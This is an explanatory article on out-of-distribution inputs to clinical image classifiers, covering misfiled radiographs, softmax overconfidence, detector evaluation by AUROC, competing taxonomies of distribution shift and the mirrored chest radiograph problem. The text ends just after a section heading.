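# Out-of-distribution inputs in clinical AI: unrelated images, incorrectly acquired images and selection bias in training sets

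## What a clinical image model learns, and what lies outside its training data

In clinical AI, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image of a kind that the source of a model's training images would never, or only very rarely, produce. Hospitals use each image model for a narrow task, such as detecting pneumonia on chest radiographs (X-ray images) or diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Developers train and test the model on images suited to that task, but in use it receives whatever the hospital's software sends, which can include images that show a different body part, are badly blurred or show a disease absent from the training images.

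*A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a patient whose knee and chest are X-rayed on the same visit. Someone mixes up the labels, so the archive files the knee image as a chest radiograph and software forwards it to a lung model. The model may well classify the knee image as showing lung disease. If the hospital sorts its reading list by the model's output, the knee image can move ahead of the scan of a patient with a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), who then waits longer for a radiologist.

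The patient is hypothetical, but labelling errors of this kind are common. Medical images usually use the DICOM file format, which has a field for the body part. *Practical applications of deep learning* cites a finding by Güld and colleagues that this field was wrong in 15.3% of cases, and describes such errors as an obstacle to routing images automatically to the right algorithm. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists checked the labels at two institutions and changed 3.9% of 297,846 at one and 12.8% of 91,490 at the other. These figures include every change of category, so they do not show how often limb images reach chest models.

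A commercial product can check its inputs and still read an image it should reject, much as in the knee case. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?*, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) gave 300 radiographs from mock radiology examinations to a tool certified for chests and limbs. The tool returned no reading for 41 of the 42 radiographs that were unsuitable for it, but reported a pneumothorax on the other, a normal radiograph of a child's abdomen.

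### Training on pairs of images and labels

The lung model in the knee case is the task model, the one that does the clinical job. It is a classifier, which turns the pixels of an image into one number for each possible diagnosis. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a well-known example, *CheXNet*, on 112,120 frontal chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. Software had labelled each radiograph with up to 14 findings extracted from the radiologists' written reports.

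Training goes repeatedly through pairs of images and labels. For each radiograph, the network computes a probability of, say, pneumonia. A loss function compares this with the label by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the label is "pneumonia", an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

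During training, a model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the labels, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a reason. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes a network that distinguished chest radiographs from abdominal ones with 100% accuracy. A heat map of the regions that most influenced its output highlighted heart monitor leads and the buttons on the patient's gown, whereas a radiologist would have used the lungs and bones. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training set but has no medical connection to it, is called a shortcut.

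For the same reason, little stops a lung model from classifying a knee image as if it were a chest radiograph. Training rewards features that separate one chest radiograph from another, but because the training set contains no knees, it doesn't reward features that separate chests from knees. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently classify an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, even if it looks like neither.

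### The training distribution

Statisticians treat the training pairs as draws from a probability distribution, P(X,Y), where X is the image and Y is its label. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses this distribution to define "in-distribution". For a chest model, P(X,Y) is relatively high for a frontal radiograph of an enlarged heart labelled "cardiomegaly", low for the same radiograph labelled "hernia", and almost zero for a knee image with any label.

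The training set is a finite sample from a population with particular hospitals, scanners, patients and labelling habits, and that population is the training distribution. A new radiograph counts as in-distribution if this population could easily have produced it, even if it matches no training image. Nobody can write down the distribution P(X,Y) for real radiographs, so deciding where it ends is partly a matter of judgement. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say that the meaning of "distribution" should depend on the application. They also offer a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model cannot, or should not, generalize.

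A validation score has the same limits. Rajpurkar and colleagues split their images at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. Random splitting is good practice, but it means the validation and test images come from the same P(X,Y) as the training images. The score therefore estimates how the model will do only on images from that distribution. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) accordingly treat a model's expertise as its validation score on the training distribution, and say that a safe system withholds its diagnosis for images outside that distribution.

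A system can perform much worse in a hospital than in training even when every input is a chest radiograph. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at a hospital. F1 combines the share of abnormal images that a system detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. Some of the fall may be due to the lower share of abnormal images at the hospital (27.9%, compared with 48.4% in the training set), because F1 depends on that share. A system that classified 83% of abnormal and 83% of normal images correctly in both places would still drop from about 0.83 to about 0.73. The rest may be partly because the hospital's radiologists had clinical information besides the image. Many of the cases that the system missed were also rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared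 in only 0.46% of the training examples.

Most clinical models are trained on a single kind of image. A frontal chest radiograph is taken with X-rays passing between the front and back of the chest, and a lateral one is taken from the side. A fundus photograph shows the retina at the back of the eye. A histology slide holds a thin slice of stained tissue, which is viewed or photographed through a microscope. A dermatology photograph shows a patch of skin, sometimes through a lighted magnifier. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sections of the body. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) forms images from radio signals that the body's hydrogen atoms emit in a strong magnetic field.

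### Why every input gets a diagnosis

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label. When exactly one label should apply, a function called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

If a model with two labels, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", produces raw scores of 2 and -1, softmax computes e² (about 7.39) and e⁻¹ (about 0.37) and divides each by their total, 7.76. The outputs are about 95% and 5%. Softmax uses only the two scores, not the picture, so if the earlier layers happen to turn a picture of a knee into 2 and -1, the output is still "95% pneumonia". The percentages depend only on the gap between the scores, so 12 and 9 would also give 95%, while a gap of 6 would give 99.8%. Because the percentages always add up to 100 across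 the two labels, the model has no way to output "neither", and the 95% assumes that one of the labels is right.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%. The paper attributes such high probabilities to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that a small increase in one raw score can change the probabilities substantially. As a result, classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong output with no sign of a problem.

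Chest models usually work differently, because a patient can have several findings at once. The 14-finding version of CheXNet has a separate output for each disease and puts each raw score x through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A score of 2 becomes 88% and a score of -1 becomes 27%. The outputs do not have to add up to 100%, so all 14 can be low at once.

A chest radiograph classifier with 14 outputs can give low values on all of them for an image of a knee, but this is also the correct result for a healthy chest, so the knee can be mistaken for a patient with clear lungs. Wollek and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they adapted CheXNet, and added a fifteenth output for "no finding". A healthy chest should then produce a high value on the fifteenth output, and low values on all 15 can indicate "not a chest radiograph", provided that the network is trained to produce them for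 such images.

### Detectors, thresholds and AUROC

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Hong and colleagues write this condition as s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the score for input x and τ is the threshold. The score may come from the task model's outputs, its inner layers or a separate model.

When a detector's scores for chest and knee radiographs overlap, no threshold separates the two groups. For example, a detector might score three chest radiographs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two knee radiographs 0.3 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags both knees but also one chest, which is a false rejection if the lung model could have handled that image correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all three chests but also one knee.

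The usual measure of such a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. In the example, the knee scores higher in five of the six knee-chest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

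Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a model does the clinical task itself, separating diseased from healthy images, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Wollek and colleagues report both for their version of CheXNet, which averaged 0.83 at recognizing its chest labels and scored 0.5 at telling chest radiographs from images of other body parts. The second score was 0.5 because the plain model had no detector and accepted every image, a false positive rate of 100%. Any method that treats all images alike scores 0.5.

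AUROC also does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If misfiled images are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

### Anomalies, uncertainty and mistakes

In medical imaging, "anomaly detection" mostly means finding disease as a departure from healthy images, often with a model trained only on healthy ones. An OOD detector, as Hong and colleagues point out, instead supports a separate model that performs another task. An anomaly detector trained on healthy chest radiographs should flag an ordinary radiograph showing pneumonia, but an OOD detector attached to a pneumonia model should accept it, because that model is meant to find pneumonia. Some papers call both tasks OOD detection, so two scores published under that name may not measure the same thing.

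Uncertainty estimation is harder to distinguish from OOD detection, because many OOD detectors use it. It measures how doubtful each prediction is, and Hong and colleagues trace the doubt to several sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a faint shadow that could indicate either of two diseases stays ambiguous however many radiographs the model trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. Part of it reflects a poor fit between the model and its training set, and part a mismatch between the training set and the new image. Only the mismatch makes an input OOD, but a single uncertainty score combines it with the other sources of doubt.

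Li and colleagues found that uncertainty did not reliably distinguish familiar images from OOD ones in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, so more than one label fits. The models were highly uncertain about these photographs, and uncertainty scores separated them from pictures of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models were no more uncertain about pictures of striped textures, which were OOD, than about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

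A model's confidence still carries some information about whether an input resembles its training data. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The noise averaged 91% confidence, but real digits tended to score higher still. Li and colleagues accept that such scores can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but object that they don't measure whether an input is out of distribution. For example, with unlimited training pictures of cats and dogs, epistemic uncertainty about the model's weights would shrink towards zero, but an airplane would be as unlike the training data as before. The argument seems sound, though it leaves open how often uncertainty and unfamiliarity diverge on medical images.

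Predicting the task model's mistakes is a separate problem from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses "misclassification detection" only for spotting wrong predictions on in-distribution inputs. A lung model can miss pneumonia on an ordinary chest radiograph and correctly find it on one from a type of scanner that its training set never included.

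## Three kinds of out-of-distribution input, and other ways to divide them

Researchers have classified the reasons an image can fall outside a training distribution in several ways. Cao and colleagues divide OOD inputs into three categories: unrelated images, incorrectly acquired images and images missing from the training set because of selection bias.

Unrelated images have nothing to do with the model's task. Examples are an MRI scan sent to a model trained on X-ray images and, less obviously wrong, a wrist radiograph sent to a chest model. Incorrectly acquired images, which Cao and colleagues call "incorrectly prepared", show the right subject, but something went wrong in taking or processing them. Examples for chest radiographs include blur, poor contrast, a lateral view sent to a model trained on frontal views, the wrong file format and a change in the acquisition protocol (the procedure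 and settings for taking the image). The selection-bias category covers kinds of image that the training set lacks because of how developers assembled it, such as images of a disease that no training image shows.

Cao and colleagues justify this division by saying that different mistakes and biases can occur at different stages of data acquisition. They do not go through the stages, but the sequence is easy to reconstruct for a lung model. Developers choose the images for the training set and may leave out a disease. Later, in a hospital, a radiographer positions the patient and takes the image. Software processes and stores the image, then sends it to a model, possibly the wrong one. An image in the selection-bias category has nothing wrong with it, because the gap is in the training set.

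The same image can change category when the training set changes. When Cao and colleagues tested a model trained on frontal chest radiographs, they counted lateral views as incorrectly acquired. They did the reverse for a model trained on lateral views.

Cao and colleagues do not always follow their own definitions. One model in their benchmark detects cancer in slides of lymph node tissue, and they classify slides of kidney and intestine as incorrect preparation for that model. But they classify a wrist radiograph as unrelated when the model expects chest radiographs. In both cases the imaging technique is right and the part of the body is wrong, so the images should be in the same category.

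### Three later divisions

*DIAGNOSE* (Kothawade, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes four scenarios: (A) unrelated images, (B) incorrectly acquired images, (C) images that show the right organ from a different view, and (D) images from a different hospital. Scenarios A and B are much like two of the kinds in the three-way division. None of the four covers an unseen disease.

In their scenarios, Kothawade and colleagues judge images by whether they suit the place where the model will be used, whereas Cao and colleagues judge them by whether they resemble the training data. Kothawade and colleagues use this criterion because *DIAGNOSE* is a method for active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks images from an unlabelled pool for doctors to label, and the model then trains on them. Images of the wrong kind waste the doctors' time and can make the model worse. In the test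 of scenario A, for example, the pool held 1,061 images of skin lesions and 5,000 everyday photographs.

Kothawade and colleagues rank the scenarios from A (easiest) to D (hardest) because the unwanted images become increasingly similar to the wanted ones. Their method's advantage in accuracy over other methods shrank from about 5–7% in scenario A to 4–5% in B and 2–4% in C. This fits the proposed order but is weak evidence for it, because the tests differed in more than the type of unwanted image. Scenario A used skin images while B and C used abdominal CT scans, and the initial labelled sets contained 140, 110 and 50 images respectively.

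Hong and colleagues start from the properties of an image instead. They list seven factors that can differ between a new image and the training set:

- modality, meaning the imaging technique, such as CT or MRI
- the area of the body
- the imaging view
- image quality
- acquisition protocol and preprocessing
- the class of the target, such as the disease to be recognized
- the cohort, meaning the group of patients

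Hong and colleagues then group the factors into three types of shift. A difference in modality or area is a contextual shift, and a new class of target is a semantic shift. A difference in any of the other four factors is a covariate shift, which changes how an image looks but not the possible diagnoses.

The names "semantic" and "covariate" come from the general framework by Yang and colleagues, which has only those two types. Covariate shift changes only P(X), the distribution of images. Semantic shift introduces a new class, so it also changes P(Y), the distribution of labels. For a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift and a photograph of a frog is a semantic shift.

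Hong and colleagues argue that two types are too few for medicine. Suppose a model that distinguishes lung opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest radiographs receives a radiograph with poor contrast and a CT slice, both from patients with lung opacity. Lung opacity is one of the model's labels, so both images count as covariate shift in the two-type framework. But the poor radiograph still has many of the features the model learned, and the model may classify it correctly, while Hong and colleagues consider any prediction on the CT slice meaningless. They added a third type, contextual shift, to separate the two cases.

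*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of departure from the training data. Covariate-shifted images still fit the model's labels but look somewhat different from the training images. Near-OOD images resemble the training images but usually show something new, and far-OOD images come from a different medical setting. One test uses a model trained on T1-weighted brain MRI scans, a common type, to separate patients with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. T2-weighted scans, which use different scanner settings that change how bright each tissue appears, count as covariate-shifted. Scans showing strokes or brain tumours are near-OOD, and scans of the heart or abdomen are far-OOD.

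Gutbrod and colleagues agree that Hong and colleagues' types are more precise than the older two-type framework, but say they do not account for some semantic shifts, such as those between species. Gutbrod and colleagues' tests include tumour cells from dogs and surgery on pigs. Hong and colleagues could treat another species as a different cohort, but that would make it a covariate shift rather than a semantic one. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore return to the older framework with one change. They class a difference in context as near-OOD if it is large enough that one would expect the model to become unreliable.

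### How the divisions map onto each other

The table below applies the four divisions to a model trained on frontal chest radiographs of adults without implants. A dagger marks an inference from a paper's definitions or from a similar example.

| Input | Cao and colleagues | Kothawade and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | Unrelated | A: unrelated | Contextual | Far-OOD | None |
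| Wrist radiograph | Unrelated | A: unrelated† | Contextual | Far-OOD† | None |
| Chest CT slice, diagnosis in the label set | Unrelated† | A or B† | Contextual | Near-OOD† | Whether it is unrelated or a near relative |
| Blurred radiograph | Incorrectly acquired | B: incorrectly acquired | Covariate | Covariate-shifted | None |
| Lateral radiograph | Incorrectly acquired | C: different view | Covariate | Covariate-shifted† | Whether it is a mistake |
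| Radiograph from a hospital with another protocol | Incorrectly acquired | D: different hospital | Covariate | Covariate-shifted† | Whether it is a mistake |
| Child's radiograph | Incorrectly acquired | No scenario | Covariate (cohort) | Covariate-shifted† | Whether the image or the patient differs |
| Radiograph showing an implant | Selection bias† | No scenario | Covariate (cohort) | Near-OOD† | Whether the implant is a new class |
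| Disease absent from training | Selection bias | No scenario | Semantic | Near-OOD | Missing from one division |

Gutbrod and colleagues also match Cao's categories to their own levels, equating incorrect preparation with covariate-shifted images, selection bias with near-OOD and unrelated images with far-OOD. This fits a blurred radiograph and a photograph of a cat, but not several of the other inputs.

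### Four hard cases

A lateral radiograph is usually a good image. At the Japanese hospital where Mitsuyama and colleagues tested their model for checking chest radiographs, 9,326 of 87,510 (about 11%) were lateral, far too many to be accidents. The mistake is sending a lateral view to a model trained on frontal ones, which makes the cause more like that of the misfiled knee image than that of a blurred radiograph. A radiographer may need to repeat a blurred radiograph, but a lateral one only has to go to another model or straight to a radiologist. Kothawade and colleagues avoid this classification problem by treating views as a separate scenario.

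Cao's benchmark groups children's radiographs with incorrectly prepared images, although they were not prepared incorrectly. If the training set contains only adults, they fit the definition of selection bias. Cao and colleagues probably grouped them this way because they took these images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest radiographs, and list "pediatric" as one of its five views, alongside lateral and frontal ones. Hong and colleagues give a child's radiograph as an example of a new cohort, which seems the better description.

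The patient's age and how the image is taken are also separate properties. When Mitsuyama and colleagues prepared PadChest for a model meant for adults, they removed 7,607 radiographs because of the patient's age and another four, apparently of adults, because the radiographer had used a paediatric protocol. The age rule puts any child's radiograph outside that model's training distribution, however well the radiographer takes it.

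An implant could belong to several categories. Hong and colleagues treat a chest radiograph with an implant as a new cohort, like a child's radiograph, because it comes from a kind of patient that the training set lacks. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026), a study of models that generate medical images, treats vascular stents (tubes that hold a blood vessel open) as previously unseen structures, which is closer to a semantic shift. *DIsoN* (2025), which tests a detector on several kinds of medical image, classes rulers and text on skin and ultrasound images as artefacts, a setting separate from semantic and covariate shift. A ruler, unlike an implant, is not part of the patient's body, but both add an object that the model has no label for. In some cases the category depends on the label set, since a pacemaker is the target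 for a model that detects pacemakers.

The definitions differ most on a CT slice from a patient whose diagnosis is in the label set. Under Cao's definition it is unrelated, because it comes from another imaging technique. In Yang's framework it is a covariate shift, because the label still applies, and Hong and colleagues class it as a contextual shift. Gutbrod and colleagues class brain CT scans as near-OOD for their Alzheimer's model, even though the scans show the same group of patients as the MRI scans. Their reason is that brain shrinkage, which matters for the diagnosis, is less visible on CT. T2-weighted scans also differ from the training images in how the scanner produced them, but Gutbrod and colleagues class them as covariate-shifted, so only a judgement about how well the model would cope separates them from the CT scans.

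That judgement affects how researchers score a detector. Some benchmarks for everyday photographs group covariate-shifted images with in-distribution ones, because a good model should handle both. If such a benchmark counted CT slices as covariate-shifted, a detector that flagged them would be making false rejections, which would lower its score. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the groups separate and test whether detectors can tell covariate-shifted images from in-distribution ones. They point out that medical training data are often scarce, so a developer may find it easier to detect covariate-shifted images than to make the model work on them.

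### The mirrored chest radiograph

On a normal chest radiograph, the tip of the heart points to the patient's left. About one person in 10,000 to 12,000 has dextrocardia, in which it points to the right. If the abdominal organs have also swapped sides, the patient has situs inversus totalis. People can live with this for decades without knowing. *Incidental Finding of Dextrocardia with Situs Inversus in a 59-Year-Old Man* (Edzie, Dzefi-Tettey and colleagues, 2019) describes a police officer who had an ultrasound scan for urinary problems. The scan showed his liver on the left, and a chest radiograph and heart ultrasound confirmed that his heart was on the right.

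A mistake with a file can produce almost the same picture. Radiology Masterclass' *Dextrocardia with situs inversus*, a teaching page, shows two similar radiographs, one of a patient with reversed organs and one of a patient with normal anatomy whose radiographer had accidentally flipped the image and labelled it incorrectly. Examining the patients settled which was which, because the heartbeat was strongest on the right in the patient with reversed organs and on the left in the other.

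The flipped file is an incorrectly acquired image by Cao's definitions. The radiograph of the patient with reversed organs is a correct image of rare anatomy, so it falls under selection bias if the training set contains no such patients. The two images are nearly identical but belong to different categories because the categories are based on why an image is unfamiliar, which may not be clear from the image alone.

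The other divisions have the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues would probably call both images covariate shift, but would attribute the flipped file to preprocessing and the patient's image to cohort. On Gutbrod's levels, the flipped file would be covariate-shifted because it is a processing error, while the patient's image could be near-OOD because it shows an unseen condition. Two almost identical images would then be at different levels, even though the levels are supposed to reflect distance from the training data.

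A detector that receives only pixels computes its score s(x) from the image x alone, so it gives identical images the same score, and no threshold can separate them. If flipped files and reversed patients produced exactly the same images, any such detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 at telling one group from the other, and more training data or a better network would not help. The detector could still usefully flag both as unfamiliar, since both differ from ordinary radiographs.

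Real images may contain a few clues that they have been flipped. Radiographers mark the sides of the body with the letter R or L, and they are advised to place a metal marker in the X-ray beam before the exposure. If someone later flips the file, the marker flips too, so it stays beside the correct side of the body and its letter may appear in mirror writing. But digital systems also let radiographers add a marker afterwards, and *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* cites evidence that this has led to more wrong and missing markers. In Radiopaedia's *Spurious dextrocardia*, someone had saved a radiograph back to front and then put the marker on the wrong side, so the marker matched the flipped image. Only the patient's earlier images revealed the error.

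A detector could also use how common each cause is to guess why an image is mirrored. According to Radiology Masterclass, labelling errors are more common than dextrocardia. Suppose 100,000 radiographs include 100 flipped files, an invented number, and 10 from patients with reversed organs. Software that called every mirrored image a flipped file would be right in 100 of 110 cases, about 91%, but wrong about every patient with reversed organs.

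Those errors could do harm, because the two causes need opposite remedies. For a flipped file, the radiology department should restore the orientation and correct the marker. If staff "corrected" the radiograph of a patient with reversed organs, they would erase the evidence of the condition, and Edzie and colleagues warn that surgery can cause serious harm when nobody knows the patient has it. That patient's image should stay as it is, and any software designed for normal anatomy needs another method. *Myocardial Perfusion Spect Imaging in Dextrocardia* reports that when the usual protocol for scanning blood flow in the heart muscle is applied to a patient with dextrocardia, two walls of the heart swap places in the image, and a healthy wall can appear to have a defect. The scanner's software needs a separate protocol for such patients.

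When a detector flags a mirrored radiograph, staff should therefore investigate the cause. Radiopaedia's *Situs inversus* recommends checking the marker, then asking the technician whether the image was flipped, then calling the patient back for an ultrasound. Earlier images can also help. None of this information is in the pixels that the detector received.

*Situs inversus on flipped and incorrectly labelled chest x-ray* (Knipe, 2014) describes a patient with reversed organs whose radiograph was also stored as a mirror image, with the R marker on her left side. The two reversals should cancel out, leaving the heart where a viewer expects it. A detector would then be unlikely to flag the image, but a report based on it could place an infection in the wrong lung.

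### Choosing a division for a purpose

Cao's division is the most useful for deciding who should fix a problem. Whoever manages the hospital's software should fix misrouting, the radiographer should correct acquisition errors, and the developer should fill gaps in the training set. But staff may have to investigate an image before they know its category.

Hong's seven factors work better as a checklist for describing a training set's coverage, since a developer can record the set's views, protocols and age groups before the model receives any patient's image. Hong and colleagues propose a different response to each of the three types of shift. They recommend rejecting images with a contextual shift outright. They suggest that doctors label images with a semantic shift, so that the model can learn the new class, and that developers use images with a covariate shift to help the model generalize.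 Which type an image belongs to depends on the training set, as much as it does with Cao's categories. For instance, a model trained on both CT and MRI scans can accept either.

The scenarios of Kothawade and colleagues are the most direct guide for someone collecting training images for a known hospital, because they define unwanted images by that hospital's needs. Images from other sources can still be useful. In their test of scenario D, Kothawade and colleagues tried to benefit from other hospitals' tissue slides as well as the target hospital's, because the slides were so similar.

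Gutbrod's levels are designed for testing detectors on increasingly large departures from the training data. They are a less reliable guide to how easily a detector will flag an image. On the brain scans, the four best detectors separated covariate-shifted images slightly better than near-OOD ones. The effect on the task model can also depend on what the model identifies. Gutbrod and colleagues count smoke in surgical videos as a covariate shift for a model that identifies instruments, but note that the smoke often lies away from the instruments. They expect smoke to have a stronger effect on a model that identifies organs.

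Researchers do not agree on the order of difficulty either. *MARVEL* (2026), a study of OOD detection in medical images, ranks unseen classes as hardest, followed by artificially degraded images, then changes of device, modality or anatomy, and finally everyday photographs. Kothawade and colleagues rank images from another hospital as harder than incorrectly acquired ones, whereas *MARVEL* ranks a change of device as easier than degraded images.

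The meaning of "near-OOD" also varies. *MARVEL* applies it to skin images from another device that show similar cancers and to images of another body part with different conditions, but puts unseen classes from the same source in a separate level. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it for chest radiographs showing findings that the model was not designed to recognize. Two near-OOD scores are therefore comparable only if the test images differ from the training images in the same way.

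## Images unrelated to the task, and missing images

The unrelated images a model is likely to receive depend on the source of its input. If the source is a hospital's radiology archive, they are mostly other medical images. Wollek and colleagues attribute labelling errors like the one in the knee case to the manual steps in filing images. A correctly labelled image can also reach the wrong model if the software's forwarding rules are wrong. Wollek and colleagues argue that photographs are unrealistic in this setting because a radiology department's image-processing chain does not handle them.

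The kinds of unrelated images vary by setting. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, mention limb radiographs uploaded to a chest model by mistake. For software that reads fundus photographs, *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by researchers at the company VUNO, lists pictures of the outside of the eye, views through a slit lamp (a microscope for examining the eye) and chest radiographs.

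A phone app that assesses moles receives whatever photo its user takes or picks from the phone's gallery. That could realistically be a picture of a pet, and nobody trained in imaging checks it first. The upload can also fail, leaving only the user's question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) warns that a general-purpose AI model may then suggest melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as if it had received a picture.

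### Limb radiographs sent to a chest model

Wollek and colleagues trained their version of CheXNet on 78,468 chest radiographs, then tested whether it could distinguish another 22,433 chest radiographs from radiographs of other body parts. The non-chest radiographs came from three public collections: IRMA (many parts of the body), MURA (bones of the arm and hand) and Bone Age (children's hands). They removed the chest images from IRMA and tested the model on 3,860 images from each collection.

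The plain model had no way to reject an image, so it accepted every one, and its false positive rate was 100% regardless of the labels it gave. Wollek and colleagues describe this rate as the model classifying every image as lung disease, but it could have labelled some of the limb images "no finding".

Wollek and colleagues used a method they call in-distribution voting to let the model reject images. Each of the 15 outputs has its own threshold, and the system accepts an image if at least one output exceeds its threshold. An image of a healthy chest can still be accepted through the "no finding" output. Wollek and colleagues also added images that are not chest radiographs to the training set, with every label set to zero, so that an image of a knee would not exceed any of the 15 thresholds.

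The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing chest radiographs from the images in each collection. MaxLogit uses the plain model's highest raw score, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from the averages for the chest labels.

| Method | IRMA (many body parts) | MURA (arms and hands) | Bone Age (children's hands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no means of rejection | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
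| MaxLogit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Voting, trained with photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Voting, trained with photographs and IRMA images | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The MaxLogit scores show that the plain model's outputs contained some information about whether an image was a chest radiograph, but too little to be much use. Wollek and colleagues note that methods based on outputs had done considerably better when they were first tested. Much of that earlier research used everyday pictures, for example by giving pictures of house numbers to a model for classifying cars and trucks. Knee and chest radiographs are more alike, since both are greyscale and show bright bones on a dark background, which may be why a knee radiograph is harder to reject.

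Training on photographs helped, even though a radiology department would hardly ever send one to the model. By contrast, a version trained with hand radiographs as its only outside images scored 1.00 on other hand radiographs but 0.71 on the varied IRMA images. The IRMA score in the last row is near-perfect partly because the training and test images came from the same collection.

The extra training images did little harm to the clinical task when there were few of them. With 3,088 added, the average AUROC for the chest labels stayed between 0.824 and 0.833, compared with 0.830 for the plain model. It fell to between 0.802 and 0.810 when the added images outnumbered the chest radiographs. Wollek and colleagues advise developers to be cautious about deleting stray images when they clean a data set, because those images can help train and test the model.

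### False alarms and false reassurance

In the hypothetical knee case, the lung model raises a false alarm. Almughamisi and colleagues observed the opposite error when they gave a foot radiograph to their chest model. The model returned "No finding", which on a chest radiograph would mean that the patient is healthy.

One example cannot show which error is more common. The model may have defaulted to the label because 10,606 of the 15,000 radiographs in its data set (70.7%) show no abnormality. But the model's confidence was low. Its highest output was 0.541, whereas about 95% of chest radiographs produced a highest output above 0.768.

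Almughamisi and colleagues had added a detector that computes four scores and flags an image if any of them crosses its threshold. Three scores crossed their thresholds for the foot image, but the fourth, the average uncertainty of the 15 outputs, did not. In a larger test, the detector flagged all 400 limb radiographs and wrongly flagged 14 of 400 chest radiographs (3.5%). The true rate of false rejection is probably somewhat higher. Each threshold was set so that 5% of a sample of chest radiographs would cross it, so flagging an image for any one crossing should reject at least 5% of similar images.

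The same wrong image can produce opposite errors in different systems. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems with yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. For 1,852 questions about whether a particular finding was present, they replaced every radiograph with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, which are vision-language models and accept both text and images, never answered "Yes". A classifier built on the image network RAD-DINO, which receives no text, answered "Yes" to 84.0% of the questions.

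The 84.0% comes from a single photograph used repeatedly, so it is not a general rate of false alarms. The classifier has a separate output for each finding, so it must have produced the same output for a given finding every time. Another photograph could have produced a very different percentage.

Gemma-4-26B handled the cat photograph best. It declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions, nearly always because the picture showed no chest. The plain "No" from the other two vision-language models is literally true, since a cat photograph shows no pneumonia, but in a patient's record it would suggest a clear chest.

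The model's output for a knee radiograph is meaningless whether it reports disease or a normal result, and anyone who opens the image can see why. An automated queue hides the problem because it uses the output to decide which images people open first. A false alarm moves the knee radiograph up the list, so a radiologist soon finds the mistake, but other patients wait longer. A normal result moves it down the list, where it may wait for hours. If the hospital lets software clear normal radiographs without a radiologist, nobody may ever look at it. When two labels have been swapped, the patient's real chest radiograph is also filed as a knee, so the lung model never receives it.

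Wollek and colleagues also expect that repeated, obvious false alarms would quickly lead doctors to distrust the model and stop using it, even for the chest radiographs it can read.

### A gate for fundus photographs

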